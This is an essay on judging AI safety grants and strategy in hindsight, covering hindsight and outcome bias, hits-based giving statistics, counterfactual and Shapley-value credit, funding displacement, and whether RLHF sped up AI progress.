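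Hindsight bias should make such verdicts drift towards the middle. When a project succeeds, the reviewer raises his estimate of what people had expected, so the success looks less impressive. When it fails, he lowers that estimate, so the failure looks less disappointing. Sempere's results show no strong sign of this, since he rated only 5 of 17 grants as "met expectations", but nobody knows how many there would have been without the bias. Townsend avoided the problem when he checked one of Longview's old grants, because Longview had written down what it thought the grantee would achieve.

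The difficulty is greater when someone reviews the strategy of a whole community. In April 2026 a LessWrong author published *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series about how the plan for AI safety, as he had understood it in 2024, had fared. He wrote it very quickly for a writing residency. The plan was to buy time by persuading AI companies to commit to conditions under which they would stop, and then to use AI systems that were powerful but still controllable to help solve the remaining problems. People following it invested heavily in Anthropic, in evaluations and in safety techniques that worked on current models. He now thinks that many of the governance plans failed, in ways that reflect poorly on his own naivety. (One reader replied that this had been the plan of the people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, more than of the whole field.)

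The written record is best on responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a company states what capabilities it can handle safely and when it would be too dangerous to continue. The evaluation organisation METR helped to develop the idea, and the series refers to METR's 2023 post as "our original RSP blog post". The optimism its author remembers was real. METR, then called ARC Evals, described RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of a major catastrophe. The post doesn't appear to give a probability that companies would adopt strict policies and keep to them. A plan with a 20% chance of success could be called "promising" if the alternatives were worse, and someone who saw RSPs that way in 2023 wasn't naive.

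Comparing the series with older documents also reveals some small errors. The author's quotation from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) omits a condition, that the policies should halt dangerous development only "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" In his version, development continues where worries "were overblown", but METR's page has the weaker reassurance that they "have not yet emerged". METR may have edited the page since. He also dates Anthropic's pioneering of RSPs to 2024, although Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, according to AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?*. These discrepancies do little to weaken his argument that the policies turned out weaker than he had hoped. But they arose even though he took part in these events and was quoting from a document, and his other recollections have less to support them.

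For example, he recalls thinking on election night in November 2024 that AI governance would now be "on hard mode", and says this assessment has held up well. He may well have thought so, but he cites no record of it, and Fischhoff and Beyth found this kind of recollection unreliable after Nixon's trips. He also claims that Anthropic employed the largest share of AI safety talent in 2024 and employs most of it in 2026. This is hard to check because he weights people by skill and doesn't give the weights.

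He also recalls that ambitious interpretability research was contested in 2024 but attracted a lot of investment. Old grant lists and hiring records could test his recollection. *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals*, a 2023 forum post, modestly supports it by including ambitious interpretability among nine projects its author thought worth pursuing. The series' verdict that such work has largely not paid off is harder to compare with earlier expectations unless somebody wrote down how soon it was supposed to pay off.

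In the third post of *Have we already lost?*, the author recalls that many people in 2024 doubted whether Anthropic could compete with rivals that had far more computing power. This recollection is more credible because Anthropic was competing well with OpenAI by 2026, and hindsight bias would tend to make him remember that success as having been likely. He also points out that Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus a full year after GPT-4 and that it was only slightly better, which anyone can check.

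Much of this matters less if the aim is to decide what to do next. Roese and Vohs point out that hindsight knowledge is useful for current and future decisions, but causes errors when people use it to judge what someone should have known earlier. The series' author wanted to work out a new plan, which mainly requires being right about what has failed. Whether he was naive in 2024 is a separate question that he can't answer reliably from memory.

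### When a failure really was foreseeable

Funders can use hindsight bias as an excuse. If they could dismiss every criticism of a failed grant as hindsight, no grant would count as a mistake, but some grants are mistakes even on the evidence available at the time. Fischhoff allowed in his own paper that learning an outcome can justify changing an estimate. Someone who had seen four wars like the Gurkha campaign, two of them won by the Gurkhas, would be right to raise her estimate of their chances above 50% after learning of another Gurkha victory. Companies in other industries had also made voluntary commitments before 2023, so a careful person could have checked how often they kept them. If most had lapsed, expecting AI companies to behave differently would have required a good reason.

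When someone claims that a failure was foreseeable, as critics have about Redwood Research's first project, it helps to check whether anyone wrote down a warning beforehand and whether that warning matches the failure. METR's condition about accurate evaluations was a real warning, published in advance, but the series' author complains that other companies wrote weaker policies and that Anthropic later relaxed its own. METR's condition was about a different problem, so it isn't evidence that anyone foresaw these.

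Dated arguments from the period are easy to find. LessWrong's index page *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) lists posts such as *RSPs are pauses done right*, from October 2023, and Anthropic's reflections on its own policy, from May 2024. Before deciding who had been naive, a reviewer could read these posts and record what each writer expected companies to do.

A written warning still isn't enough, because a person who predicts failure often enough will sometimes be right. Of the 17 LTFF grants that Sempere rated, six failed or fell short of hopes. A critic who had confidently warned against all 17 would have been right about those six and could now produce six written warnings that look impressive. To judge whether the critic had any insight, a reviewer also needs to see the other 11 warnings. The same problem arises with the 2024 plan. Someone who confidently predicted that voluntary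 commitments would weaken and that Anthropic would fall behind would have been right only about the commitments, and is more likely to remind people of that prediction.

The test will miss some foresight, because people in a small field may keep their doubts about a colleague's project to themselves. But they don't have to publish those doubts to get credit later. A dated email to the funder would be enough, provided the reviewer can also see the emails about projects that went well.

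## How can a bet be judged when most bets are expected to fail?

Sometimes the dated forecast a reviewer needs shows that the grantmaker expected the project to fail. This is normal in hits-based giving, where the funder counts on a few large successes to make up for many failures. The reviewer can then learn very little about the decision from a single failure, and more from a success, though usually less than it seems.

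### Why a funder would plan to fail

Holden Karnofsky set out the approach in a 2016 essay, when he and Cari Tuna had to approve every grant that Open Philanthropy made. He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing. He considered them equally promising because both would prevent 500 deaths on average. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough.

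Karnofsky suspected that risky philanthropy would often turn out to be better than the safer kind. Philanthropists don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, so they can tolerate failures that companies and governments can't. He also had historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the agricultural research that people commonly credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick funded crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky thought that a funder with one success like these and many failures would probably have done very well per dollar. But he was reasoning from the successes and had no count of the failures that went with them.

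This approach is difficult to review because Karnofsky gave up several things that outsiders normally use to tell a good grant from a bad one, including strong evidence, expert agreement and a full written justification. He admitted that a funder working this way would often look overconfident and underinformed, and would run some risk of being both. He thought people could still tell the difference by checking whether the funder was open about its uncertainty, had studied the case against its own ideas and dealt honestly with others. A reviewer can check these things without waiting for results, but a badly informed funder can easily write in a modest tone.

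### Judging the result anyway

People find it hard to judge a bet by its odds once they know how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions to 20 students. In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician chose to operate. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew the odds in both versions, so hindsight bias can't easily explain the gap.

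Each student rated both versions, spaced apart in a series of 15 cases, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, across the matched cases they rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher only 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether they should consider the outcome. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight thought they hadn't considered it, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

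Twenty students is a small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77. These effects are two to three times the average effect of 0.39 that Guilbault and colleagues found for hindsight bias, although the tasks are too different for a precise comparison. They also come from a single scenario. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it isn't clear whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

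Most of these people didn't think they were making a mistake. Only 44 said that the outcome definitely or probably shouldn't count, and even they rated the successful decisions higher, by 0.64 standard deviations. Reminding reviewers about outcome bias is therefore unlikely to be enough, since many people don't consider it a mistake and those who do still make it. Experience may help a little. Aiyer and colleagues mention research in which senior doctors showed less outcome bias, though this could be because senior doctors are slower to change their first opinion.

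The bias also affects how people judge a decision to turn something down. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man could choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, students rated his decision 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won. A funder that rejects a project can likewise expect to be judged more harshly if the project later does well without its money.

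### When a result is fair evidence

Reviewers can still learn from results. Baron and Hershey told their participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, because otherwise the result could have been informative. They described two situations in which it is. In the first, the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. If a patient dies and the judge doesn't know what risk the surgeon saw, the death is some reason to think that the risk was high. In the second, people will face similar decisions again and can learn the odds from the results. For example, a red card drawn from a deck of unknown composition is evidence of what the deck contains, but it adds nothing if the deck is known to be ordinary.

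A reviewer rarely knows everything the grantmaker knew, and nobody knows the true odds that a research project will work. This is a problem for a funder that doesn't expect to explain its decisions fully in writing. The less it writes down about its reasons, the more outsiders are entitled to judge it by its results, and hits-based giving makes those results hard to interpret.

Psychologists have argued about where fair use of a result ends and bias begins. In 1992 Hershey and Baron themselves criticised research on judging by outcomes for failing to establish that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, which is the fallacy of reasoning from "if P, then Q" and "Q" to "P". Applied to grants, the fallacy would be to argue that bad decisions lead to failure, this grant failed, and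 so the decision was bad. That doesn't follow. But if bad decisions lead to failure more often than good ones do, a failure does make it somewhat more likely that the decision was bad. (Lipshitz also thought that researchers could study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias.)

How much a reviewer can learn from a failure depends on what people predicted. Suppose a grantmaker gives a project a 90% chance of success and a sceptic gives it 50%. The sceptic's chance of failure is five times the grantmaker's, so if the project fails, that is evidence against the grantmaker's estimate. He may be right that 90% was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, but the failure is evidence against that too. Now suppose he had said 5% and the sceptic 1%. They put the chance of failure at 95% and 99%, so a failure gives a reviewer almost no new reason to prefer one of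 them to the other. A hits-based funder can fairly defend any single failed grant by saying that it was always likely to fail. The funder can say the same of every failed grant, though, so a reviewer has to look at many grants together.

### How many failures are too many?

Suppose two funders make grants that are all the same size. Funder A gets a hit from 5% of its grants and funder B from 2%. If all hits are equally valuable, A produces two and a half times as much value per grant. A reviewer who doesn't know which funder she is looking at sees a run of grants with no hits.

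| Grants without a hit | Probability under A | Probability under B | Evidence in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 50 | 8% | 36% | 4.7 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 13% | 22 to 1 |

If she started out thinking A and B equally likely, she should be 65% confident that the funder is B after 20 straight failures, and 96% confident after 100. If exactly one of the first 20 grants succeeded, the evidence would favour A, but only by 1.4 to 1. On average, she would need to see about 140 grants if the funder is A, or 190 if it is B, before the evidence favoured the right answer by 10 to 1. That is far more than the 28 grants in the two LTFF rounds that Sempere audited.

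The calculation also assumes that each grant succeeds or fails independently, which is optimistic. Many of a funder's grants may depend on the same view of how AI will develop, and may all fail if that view is wrong. A hundred such grants provide much less information than a hundred independent ones.

Counting hits is misleading when they differ greatly in size. Suppose each of A's hits is worth 10 units, while nine out of ten of B's hits are worth 10 and the tenth is worth 1,000. A's grants then average 0.5 units each and B's about 2.2, so B does more than four times as well per grant even though it succeeds less often.

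A reviewer would probably get this wrong. Only one in 500 of B's grants is a giant hit, so there is an 82% chance that its first hundred grants don't include one. She would typically find two ordinary hits from B and five from A, and conclude that A was better. If B's first hundred grants did include a giant hit, that one success would raise their average to about 10 units each, and she would overrate B more than fourfold. She can't tell from a hundred grants how often giant hits occur.

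### Lists of successes

Funders mostly present their records as lists of successes. One of Coefficient Giving's favourite AI safety examples is the MATS training programme, which it first funded in 2019 with a grant of $250,000. Berger writes that this early funding felt highly speculative and that many of the grantees that later mattered most "didn't start off looking that way at all". If so, other grants in those years presumably looked about as promising as MATS, and their outcomes matter for judging the funder.

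A full list of comparable grants would include every early grant for training or fieldbuilding from about the same time, with its size, what staff expected of it and what became of the grantee. It would also include later grants to the same projects, since MATS needed more than $250,000 to grow to its present size.

If MATS was the only hit among ten first grants of that size, the funder would have spent $2.5 million to find it, compared with $25 million if it was the only hit among a hundred. MATS may well be worth $25 million, so the strategy could be justified even then. But a reader should expect much less from the next ten grants if the hit rate was one in a hundred than if it was one in ten. To credit the staff with choosing well, the reader would also need to know about the applications they turned down, because a funder that approved every application would have funded MATS too.

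The former Coefficient Giving grantmaker who estimated the size of the profession also argues that AI safety grantmaking has a strong track record. The main example is again MATS, quoted from Berger's letter, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent evidence. The grantmaker adds that many of the most impressive wins are too sensitive to describe, and suggests that people considering the career ask grantmakers about them privately. This is believable, because publicity can spoil some policy work. If it's true, the public record understates what grants have achieved. But funders also have reasons to keep their failures private, and outsiders can't tell which omission is larger.

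Manifund makes a bolder claim for its regranting programme, that when a funder is looking for hits, "a few successes can prove the value" of the whole effort. If one success is worth more than the whole programme cost, the failures can't make the programme a net loss unless they did harm. A selective list of successes is enough to show this. But the conclusion depends heavily on the value assigned to the success, and the 53-fold gain that Manifund claims on Timaeus is doubtful. Even a sound valuation wouldn't show that the regrantors choose well, or that next year's money will do as much good.

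Manifund describes six successes. Besides Timaeus, they include $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, a year before he founded Eleos AI, and $190,000 for a set of questions that researchers use to test whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. The grants behind all six total about $740,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting. Manifund links to a record of every regrant, so anyone can look up the other 86%. It had an AI system rank the best regrants in retrospect and took its six examples from the top eight, but nobody seems to have used the same record to count the failures.

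In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford worried that the famous stories about risky investments reflected survivorship bias, the mistake of learning only from the cases that did well. He thought hits-based giving with poor selection could amount to giving at random. To count failures as well as hits, he suggested comparing the greatest hits of the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000 with all the money they had spent.

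By March 2017 he and a collaborator had a more detailed design, for which they offered $2,000. A volunteer would choose five large foreign aid funders that relied on hits and five that relied on evidence, and describe four grants from each. The two would then rank the 40 grants without knowing who had made them. In August Hurford reported that the project wasn't feasible. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and existing records typically began after 2000.

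Hiding the funders' names was a good idea. But the volunteer would have picked four of each funder's ten largest grants, two that seemed likely to have had the most impact and two that seemed average, so the design couldn't have shown how often a typical grant succeeds. The original plan of dividing the hits by all the money spent was cruder but came closer to answering that question.

### Was the LTFF's success rate too low or too high?

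Sempere was tentatively disappointed by the LTFF's 30 to 40% success rate, and acknowledged that the fund might be taking the right amount of risk. The commenter who concluded the opposite, that the fund was taking too little risk, wasn't sure they would still think so after another hour of thought.

In the discussion that followed, Sempere described a case in which a low success rate could be a good sign. Suppose a fund's grants are all golden tickets (huge successes), sure things or duds, and the sure things are worth much less than the average of the other two. A fund with few successes has then probably been avoiding the sure things, as it should. Sempere doubted that real grants work like this. He expected their value to vary continuously, with a long tail of increasingly large successes, and in that case repeated failure wouldn't encourage him.

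The commenter was more worried about how the fund selected its grants. If grantmakers prefer projects that look typical and fairly safe, they may have many successes but systematically miss the rare projects that account for most of the value.

Both views are reasonable, and the audit can't settle which is right because it didn't measure the size of the successes. As the commenter pointed out, 99% of the total impact could have come from a single grant, possibly even one that Sempere had rated as falling short of hopes. Sempere agreed that leaving out total value was one of the things he liked less about his audit. His figure also shouldn't be compared with the 10% in Karnofsky's example, because a grant could count as a success in the audit by keeping a community hub open, whereas Karnofsky was hoping for something like the Green Revolution.

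Labelling risky bets in advance would help somewhat, because otherwise a funder can describe any failed grant as a long shot after the fact. In the 2024 discussion of the LTFF's video game grant, one commenter asked for a proper evaluation of hits-based funding and hoped that funders had labelled their risky bets beforehand.

A bet's label is most useful if it includes a probability and a definition of a hit. It also needs a date for judging the bet, because some hits take years to become visible. Calling every grant a long shot would protect a funder only for a while. If it gives each of 100 grants a 5% chance, it should expect about five hits. If its estimates are right and the grants are independent, the chance of getting none is only 0.6%.

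### Rewarding grantmakers who have had hits

In its fundraising proposal for 2026, Manifund plans to use judgments about past bets to decide who makes the next ones. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. With another $2 million, Manifund could give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each and top up the budgets of those "who are making exciting grants". With $5 million, it might start 15 "proven" regrantors on $200,000 each and 20 others on $50,000 each. Manifund argues that it is easier to find talented people and increase their budgets when they make good grants than to expand a foundation full of professionals.

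Manifund doesn't explain how it will tell a skilled regrantor from a lucky one. Suppose 15 regrantors make ten grants each, all are equally skilled, and each grant has a 5% chance of success. On average, about six regrantors will have at least one success and nine will have none. There is a 74% chance that at least one will have two or more. Manifund would have good reason to call that person proven, even though the others are just as skilled.

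If the regrantors do differ in skill, their results contain some information about it. Suppose half of them find hits 5% of the time, like funder A, and half 2% of the time, like funder B. Among those with at least one hit in ten grants, 69% will be from the better half. Dividing all the new money equally among this group would raise the expected hit rate from 3.5% to about 4.1%, but it would exclude the 60% of better regrantors who hadn't had a hit yet.

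People also tend to take such rewards too far. In their last experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. In one version, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then from the ordinary one. When both draws won, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose again and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the student who lost had made the better decisions, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch to the ordinary one and a red card is a reason to stay.

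The same thing happens in real jobs. *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and losses, when the players had probably performed about equally well. The coaches overreacted to the losses, lowering ratings sharply and tripling player turnover. They were more biased when their ratings drew on less complete measures of performance. Grantmaking has far less complete measures than football, so a funder that rewards people by results should expect to overreact at least as much.

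Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, both regrantors, each had a part in three of the six successes on Manifund's list. They may be unusually good at choosing grants, or they may have made more grants than other people. They share two of those successes, so the list contains less independent evidence than it seems to. Manifund's full record would show how many grants each of them made and how the rest turned out.

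The top-ups for "exciting" grants may work differently, because Manifund could judge a grant exciting before anyone knows the result. This would avoid rewarding luck, but it would reward regrantors for making grants that Manifund's staff already like. One of Manifund's main arguments for regranting is that people with specialised knowledge notice opportunities that professional grantmakers miss, and some of those opportunities won't look exciting to the staff either.

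## How much of a result can be credited to one grant or researcher?

Hubinger and Abramovitch share two of the successes on Manifund's list, so anyone who adds up their records will count those two twice. People in AI safety usually handle shared credit by estimating each contributor's counterfactual impact. Sempere's *Shapley values*, a forum post he wrote before his audit of the LTFF, gives a formula for it:

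$$\text{Impact}(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Here *i* is the person, grant or organisation under review, and *N* is everyone involved. The first term is the value of what they achieved together, and the second is the value of what the others would have achieved without *i*.

A reviewer has to estimate the second term. Near-miss comparisons, which compare applicants just above a funding cut-off with those just below it, can help with a large programme but not with a single grant. Even with a perfect estimate, she would get strange totals if she applied the formula to every contributor.

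### Why the shares don't add up

Suppose a safety technique is worth 100, in arbitrary units, and needed both a particular researcher and a particular funder. Each has an impact of 100, because the world would have lost the whole technique if either had dropped out. Both figures are correct, but adding them is a mistake because the total of 200 is twice what the technique is worth.

Sempere gives an example from global health in which saving a life needs all four of the organisations involved, and each spends $5,000. Each can truthfully say that it saved a life for $5,000, although saving another would cost $20,000. Someone who read all four annual reports could easily conclude that $20,000 would save four lives.

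Now suppose two researchers find the technique independently in the same month. If either had not found it, the other still would have, so each has an impact of zero and their shares of the credit add up to zero. Sempere's example is Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later forum essay that builds on his post, uses the AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines, each of which added comparatively little once the other two existed.

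One reader of the essay replied that developing each vaccine was still a good decision, even if its impact was zero in hindsight, because no team knew that the others would succeed. If each team had an independent 50% chance of success, each had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, which was reason enough to try for something worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But those three chances sum to only 37.5%, while the chance that at least one team would succeed was 87.5%. A funder that backs three groups working on the same safety problem should therefore ask how much the three grants together raised the chance of a solution, because reviewing each grant separately and adding up the results would undervalue them.

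### How long would the world have waited?

When another researcher would have found the same result, they would often have found it later. Suppose a technique is worth 10 units a year for ten years, after which it is obsolete. If another group would have found it 18 months later, the grant that produced it deserves credit for only those 18 months of use, or 15 of the 100 units. People would have had the technique for the remaining eight and a half years anyway.

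A reviewer will rarely know how long the delay would have been. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that others would have found the technique after 18 months and a 30% chance that nobody would have, the expected credit is 40.5. Almost three-quarters of that comes from the 30% chance. A review therefore needs a rough date for when somebody else would have found the result and some idea of how likely that was, not just a claim that somebody would have found it eventually.

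A head start can be worth much more or less than the average. Eighteen months may be worth nothing if nobody used the technique in that time, or a great deal if a company was about to decide how to train a dangerous system. The other group also gained time to work on something else, and the grant should get credit for whatever came of that.

The same reasoning applies to people who keep a discovery quiet. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) reports that a researcher called Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning, more than a year before it became mainstream. As he understands it, she didn't publicise it widely because she worried about speeding up AI. If publicity would have made the method popular immediately, keeping it quiet delayed its adoption by about a year.

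### When one funder's money replaces another's

Even when a grant clearly paid for a project, its net effect may have been something other than that project because of displacement, in which one funder's money changes what another funder pays for.

An anonymous account in a forum discussion describes how this can happen in AI safety, though only one side of the story is public. Someone involved in a project wrote that it was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and early 2023 when it received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the lower of the project's proposed budgets, minus the $200,000. The person who first passed on the story had thought Open Philanthropy cut a grant it had already promised, and apologised after learning the order of events. An Open Philanthropy employee couldn't tell which project it was,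 but agreed that a funder that has agreed to fund something generally shouldn't then cut its grant by the full amount another funder gives.

If the account is right, the project ended up with about as much money as Open Philanthropy alone would have given it. SFF's grant left Open Philanthropy with another $200,000 to spend elsewhere. A reviewer who credited SFF with part of the project's results would be following the money correctly and still getting the impact wrong. The impact was whatever Open Philanthropy did with the money it saved, which may have been excellent, but SFF didn't choose it. (The grantee regretted not explaining that SFF's money was partly unrestricted and could have paid for other things.)

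Another grantee said Open Philanthropy had reduced his grant in the same way, which he thought was extremely reasonable because he had no use for the extra money. Oliver Habryka, who has recommended grants for SFF, suggested as a compromise that two funders of similar size each pay half of what they think a project should get. If one favours $300,000 and the other $500,000, the project gets $400,000.

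Displacement also gives donors a reason to hide their plans. In 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell described a donor who intended to give $1 million to a charity it recommended. GiveWell thought the charity should receive about $6 million in total, while the donor preferred closer to $8 million. Because the donor had told GiveWell about the gift, GiveWell could steer other money elsewhere and keep the total at $6 million. If the donor had kept quiet, the total would have been $7 million.

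In a similar example from Sempere, a charity spends $1 million on mosquito nets. The British aid department would otherwise have spent $500,000 on nets, and it now spends that money on something half as valuable. The charity's impact is worth $750,000 of nets, which is its own $1 million, minus the $500,000 it displaced, plus $250,000 for what the department did instead. To make the same calculation for an AI safety grant, a reviewer would need to know how much the other funder would have paid and where that money went. Public grant descriptions rarely include either.

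### Dividing the credit

Game theorists have a rule for dividing a joint result so that the shares always sum to the total. The Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, averages each contributor's added value over every order in which the contributors could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *S* is any group that might have joined before contributor *i*. The square brackets contain what *i* adds to that group, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group joins before *i*.

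Suppose a result worth 100 needs a researcher and either of two funders. The three parties can join in six orders, and in each order the party who completes the result gets credit for the full 100.

| Order of joining | Who completes the result |
|---|---|
| Researcher, funder A, funder B | Funder A |
| Researcher, funder B, funder A | Funder B |
| Funder A, researcher, funder B | Researcher |
| Funder B, researcher, funder A | Researcher |
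| Funder A, funder B, researcher | Researcher |
| Funder B, funder A, researcher | Researcher |

The researcher completes it in four of the six orders, so her share is 66.7 and each funder's is 16.7. The counterfactual formula would give her 100 and the funders nothing, even though the work needed money from one of them.

With a third willing funder, the researcher completes the result unless she joins first, which happens in a quarter of the orders. Her share rises to 75 and each funder's falls to 8.3. This makes sense in a field with plenty of money and few good researchers, because an additional funder matters less there. Sempere gives the same figures for an employer choosing between two or three applicants. (He also gives 85.7 for an employer with seven applicants, but that is the figure for six. With seven it would be 87.5.)

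Sempere recommends the rule because it is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. And if the same people produce two separate results, each person's share of the combined total is the sum of their shares of the two results.

He also thinks Shapley values lead to better decisions. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15, or each fund a separate project worth 10. The counterfactual formula credits each of them with 15 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one. If they wanted as much credit as possible, they would choose the joint project, and the world would get 15 instead of 20. Shapley values credit each of them with only 7.5 for the joint project, so they would choose the separate ones.

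But if Alice and Bob can talk to each other, they can see that 20 is more than 15 without a rule for dividing credit. And if Bob has already committed his $1,000 to the joint project, Alice should join him, because the total will be 15 if she does and 10 if she doesn't. If she compared Shapley shares instead, she wouldn't join, because her share would be 7.5 if she joined and 10 if she didn't.

### Who counts as a contributor?

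The shares also depend on whom the reviewer lists. Suppose funder A paid for the research and funder B was willing to but didn't. The Shapley value gives each funder 16.7, even though only A paid. If the reviewer leaves B out because it did nothing, A and the researcher get 50 each, which triples A's share with no change to its grant.

Counting one contributor as several also changes how the credit is divided. If the work needed both of two researchers, they get 83.3 between them instead of the single researcher's 66.7, and each funder's share falls by half to 8.3. Sempere found a similar effect in an invented example of a charity that reminds people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if he treats the government as one contributor, but about 45,000 if he divides it into ten agencies that were all needed. In AI safety, a funder's credit for a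 training programme would depend on whether the reviewer listed the programme as one organisation or listed its staff and mentors separately.

The Shapley value also requires much more guesswork than the counterfactual formula, which needs only one estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Calculating the Shapley value takes an estimate for every group of contributors that might have formed, and ten contributors can form more than a thousand groups. For most grants, nobody could make these estimates with much confidence.

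### Dividing credit and choosing what to fund

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that dividing a total benefit into shares can lead people to do less good. In one of his examples, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can lift them out. You could join three others on the platform, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself while a fifth person takes your place. Someone comparing shares would join them, because an equal share of the hundred miners is 25 lives rather than ten. But if you go elsewhere, 110 people are saved instead of 100.

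The Shapley value works better than equal shares, provided the calculation includes the fifth person. Your share is then 28 lives if you leave and 26 if you stay, so leaving scores higher, but only by two lives when the real difference is ten.

Counterfactual credit doesn't always favour the better choice. In the comments on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a reader considered three groups that could each attempt the same project. Each group has an independent 50% chance of success, an attempt costs 2 and success is worth 8.

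| Groups that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 |

If all three groups try, each gets a Shapley share of one third. Groups that went ahead whenever their share was positive would therefore all try, even though the third attempt costs 2 and adds only 1 in expected value. Another commenter pointed out that a positive share shows only that trying is better than doing nothing, and that a group should compare trying with its other options. That is good advice, but the counterfactual formula already shows that the third group should not try.

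Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that charity assessments assume benefits rise smoothly with the scale of a programme, when in many cases they don't. This is a problem for anyone who judges donations by the difference they make. If a campaign for an AI law needs $1 million to succeed and would achieve nothing with less, a $100,000 grant either makes no difference or secures the law, depending on how much other people give. Crediting the grant with a tenth of the campaign's success, because it supplied a tenth of the budget, would hide this.

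A reviewer deciding whether a grant was worth making should use counterfactual impact, based on what the funder could have known about everyone else's plans. The Shapley value is more useful for totals, such as how much several funders achieved together, or for dividing a prize. Reviewers who give a credit figure should state which measure they used, because in the example of the researcher and two funders, the same grant is worth 0 by one measure and 16.7 by the other.

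### When even the sign is in dispute

All these calculations assume that people agree the result was good, but people disagree about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Christiano defended in 2023. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose launch Ngo calls "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI". If speeding up AI is harmful, the people who developed RLHF may deserve blame for their share of the speedup.

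Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and then joined OpenAI in 2021. One of two arguments he quotes from Christiano is that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples of good dialogue. If so, RLHF was replaceable and had little to do with the boom.

To rebut this, Ngo cites OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. But the comparison bears on Christiano's claim only if the larger model had been through supervised training, a detail Ngo added to the quotation himself. Ngo also reports Beth Barnes's objection that the result is probably overfitted, because the training aimed to please labellers, though he doesn't think this matters much. He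 also cites Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". These examples suggest that RLHF made chatbots more pleasant to use, but they don't show how many people would have used ChatGPT without it.

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer. He thought progress would have been slower at first, but faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. People in the field call this stored-up progress an overhang.

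This could reverse the verdict on RLHF. Suppose the research brought powerful AI forward by 12 months but also used up easy improvements that would have sped up later progress by 8 months. Powerful AI then arrives 4 months sooner. If the second figure is 14 months, powerful AI arrives 2 months later, and even someone who opposes speeding up AI should be glad of the research. Nobody can observe either figure, and a full assessment would also have to count the safety benefits of RLHF.

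Ngo objects that people can use the overhang argument to defend speeding up almost anything. Safety researchers used it for algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other shortage would limit progress later, but no shortage is left if they speed up everything. He also says the argument is in some sense unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always imagine something worse than what happened. He's right, but critics of RLHF have the same problem, since they can just as easily imagine a better outcome.

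Ngo gives Christiano credit for writing a retrospective at all, but finds it defensive. He also agrees with Habryka, who had earlier criticized Christiano's arguments as unconvincing.

### Did alignment researchers mostly speed up AI?

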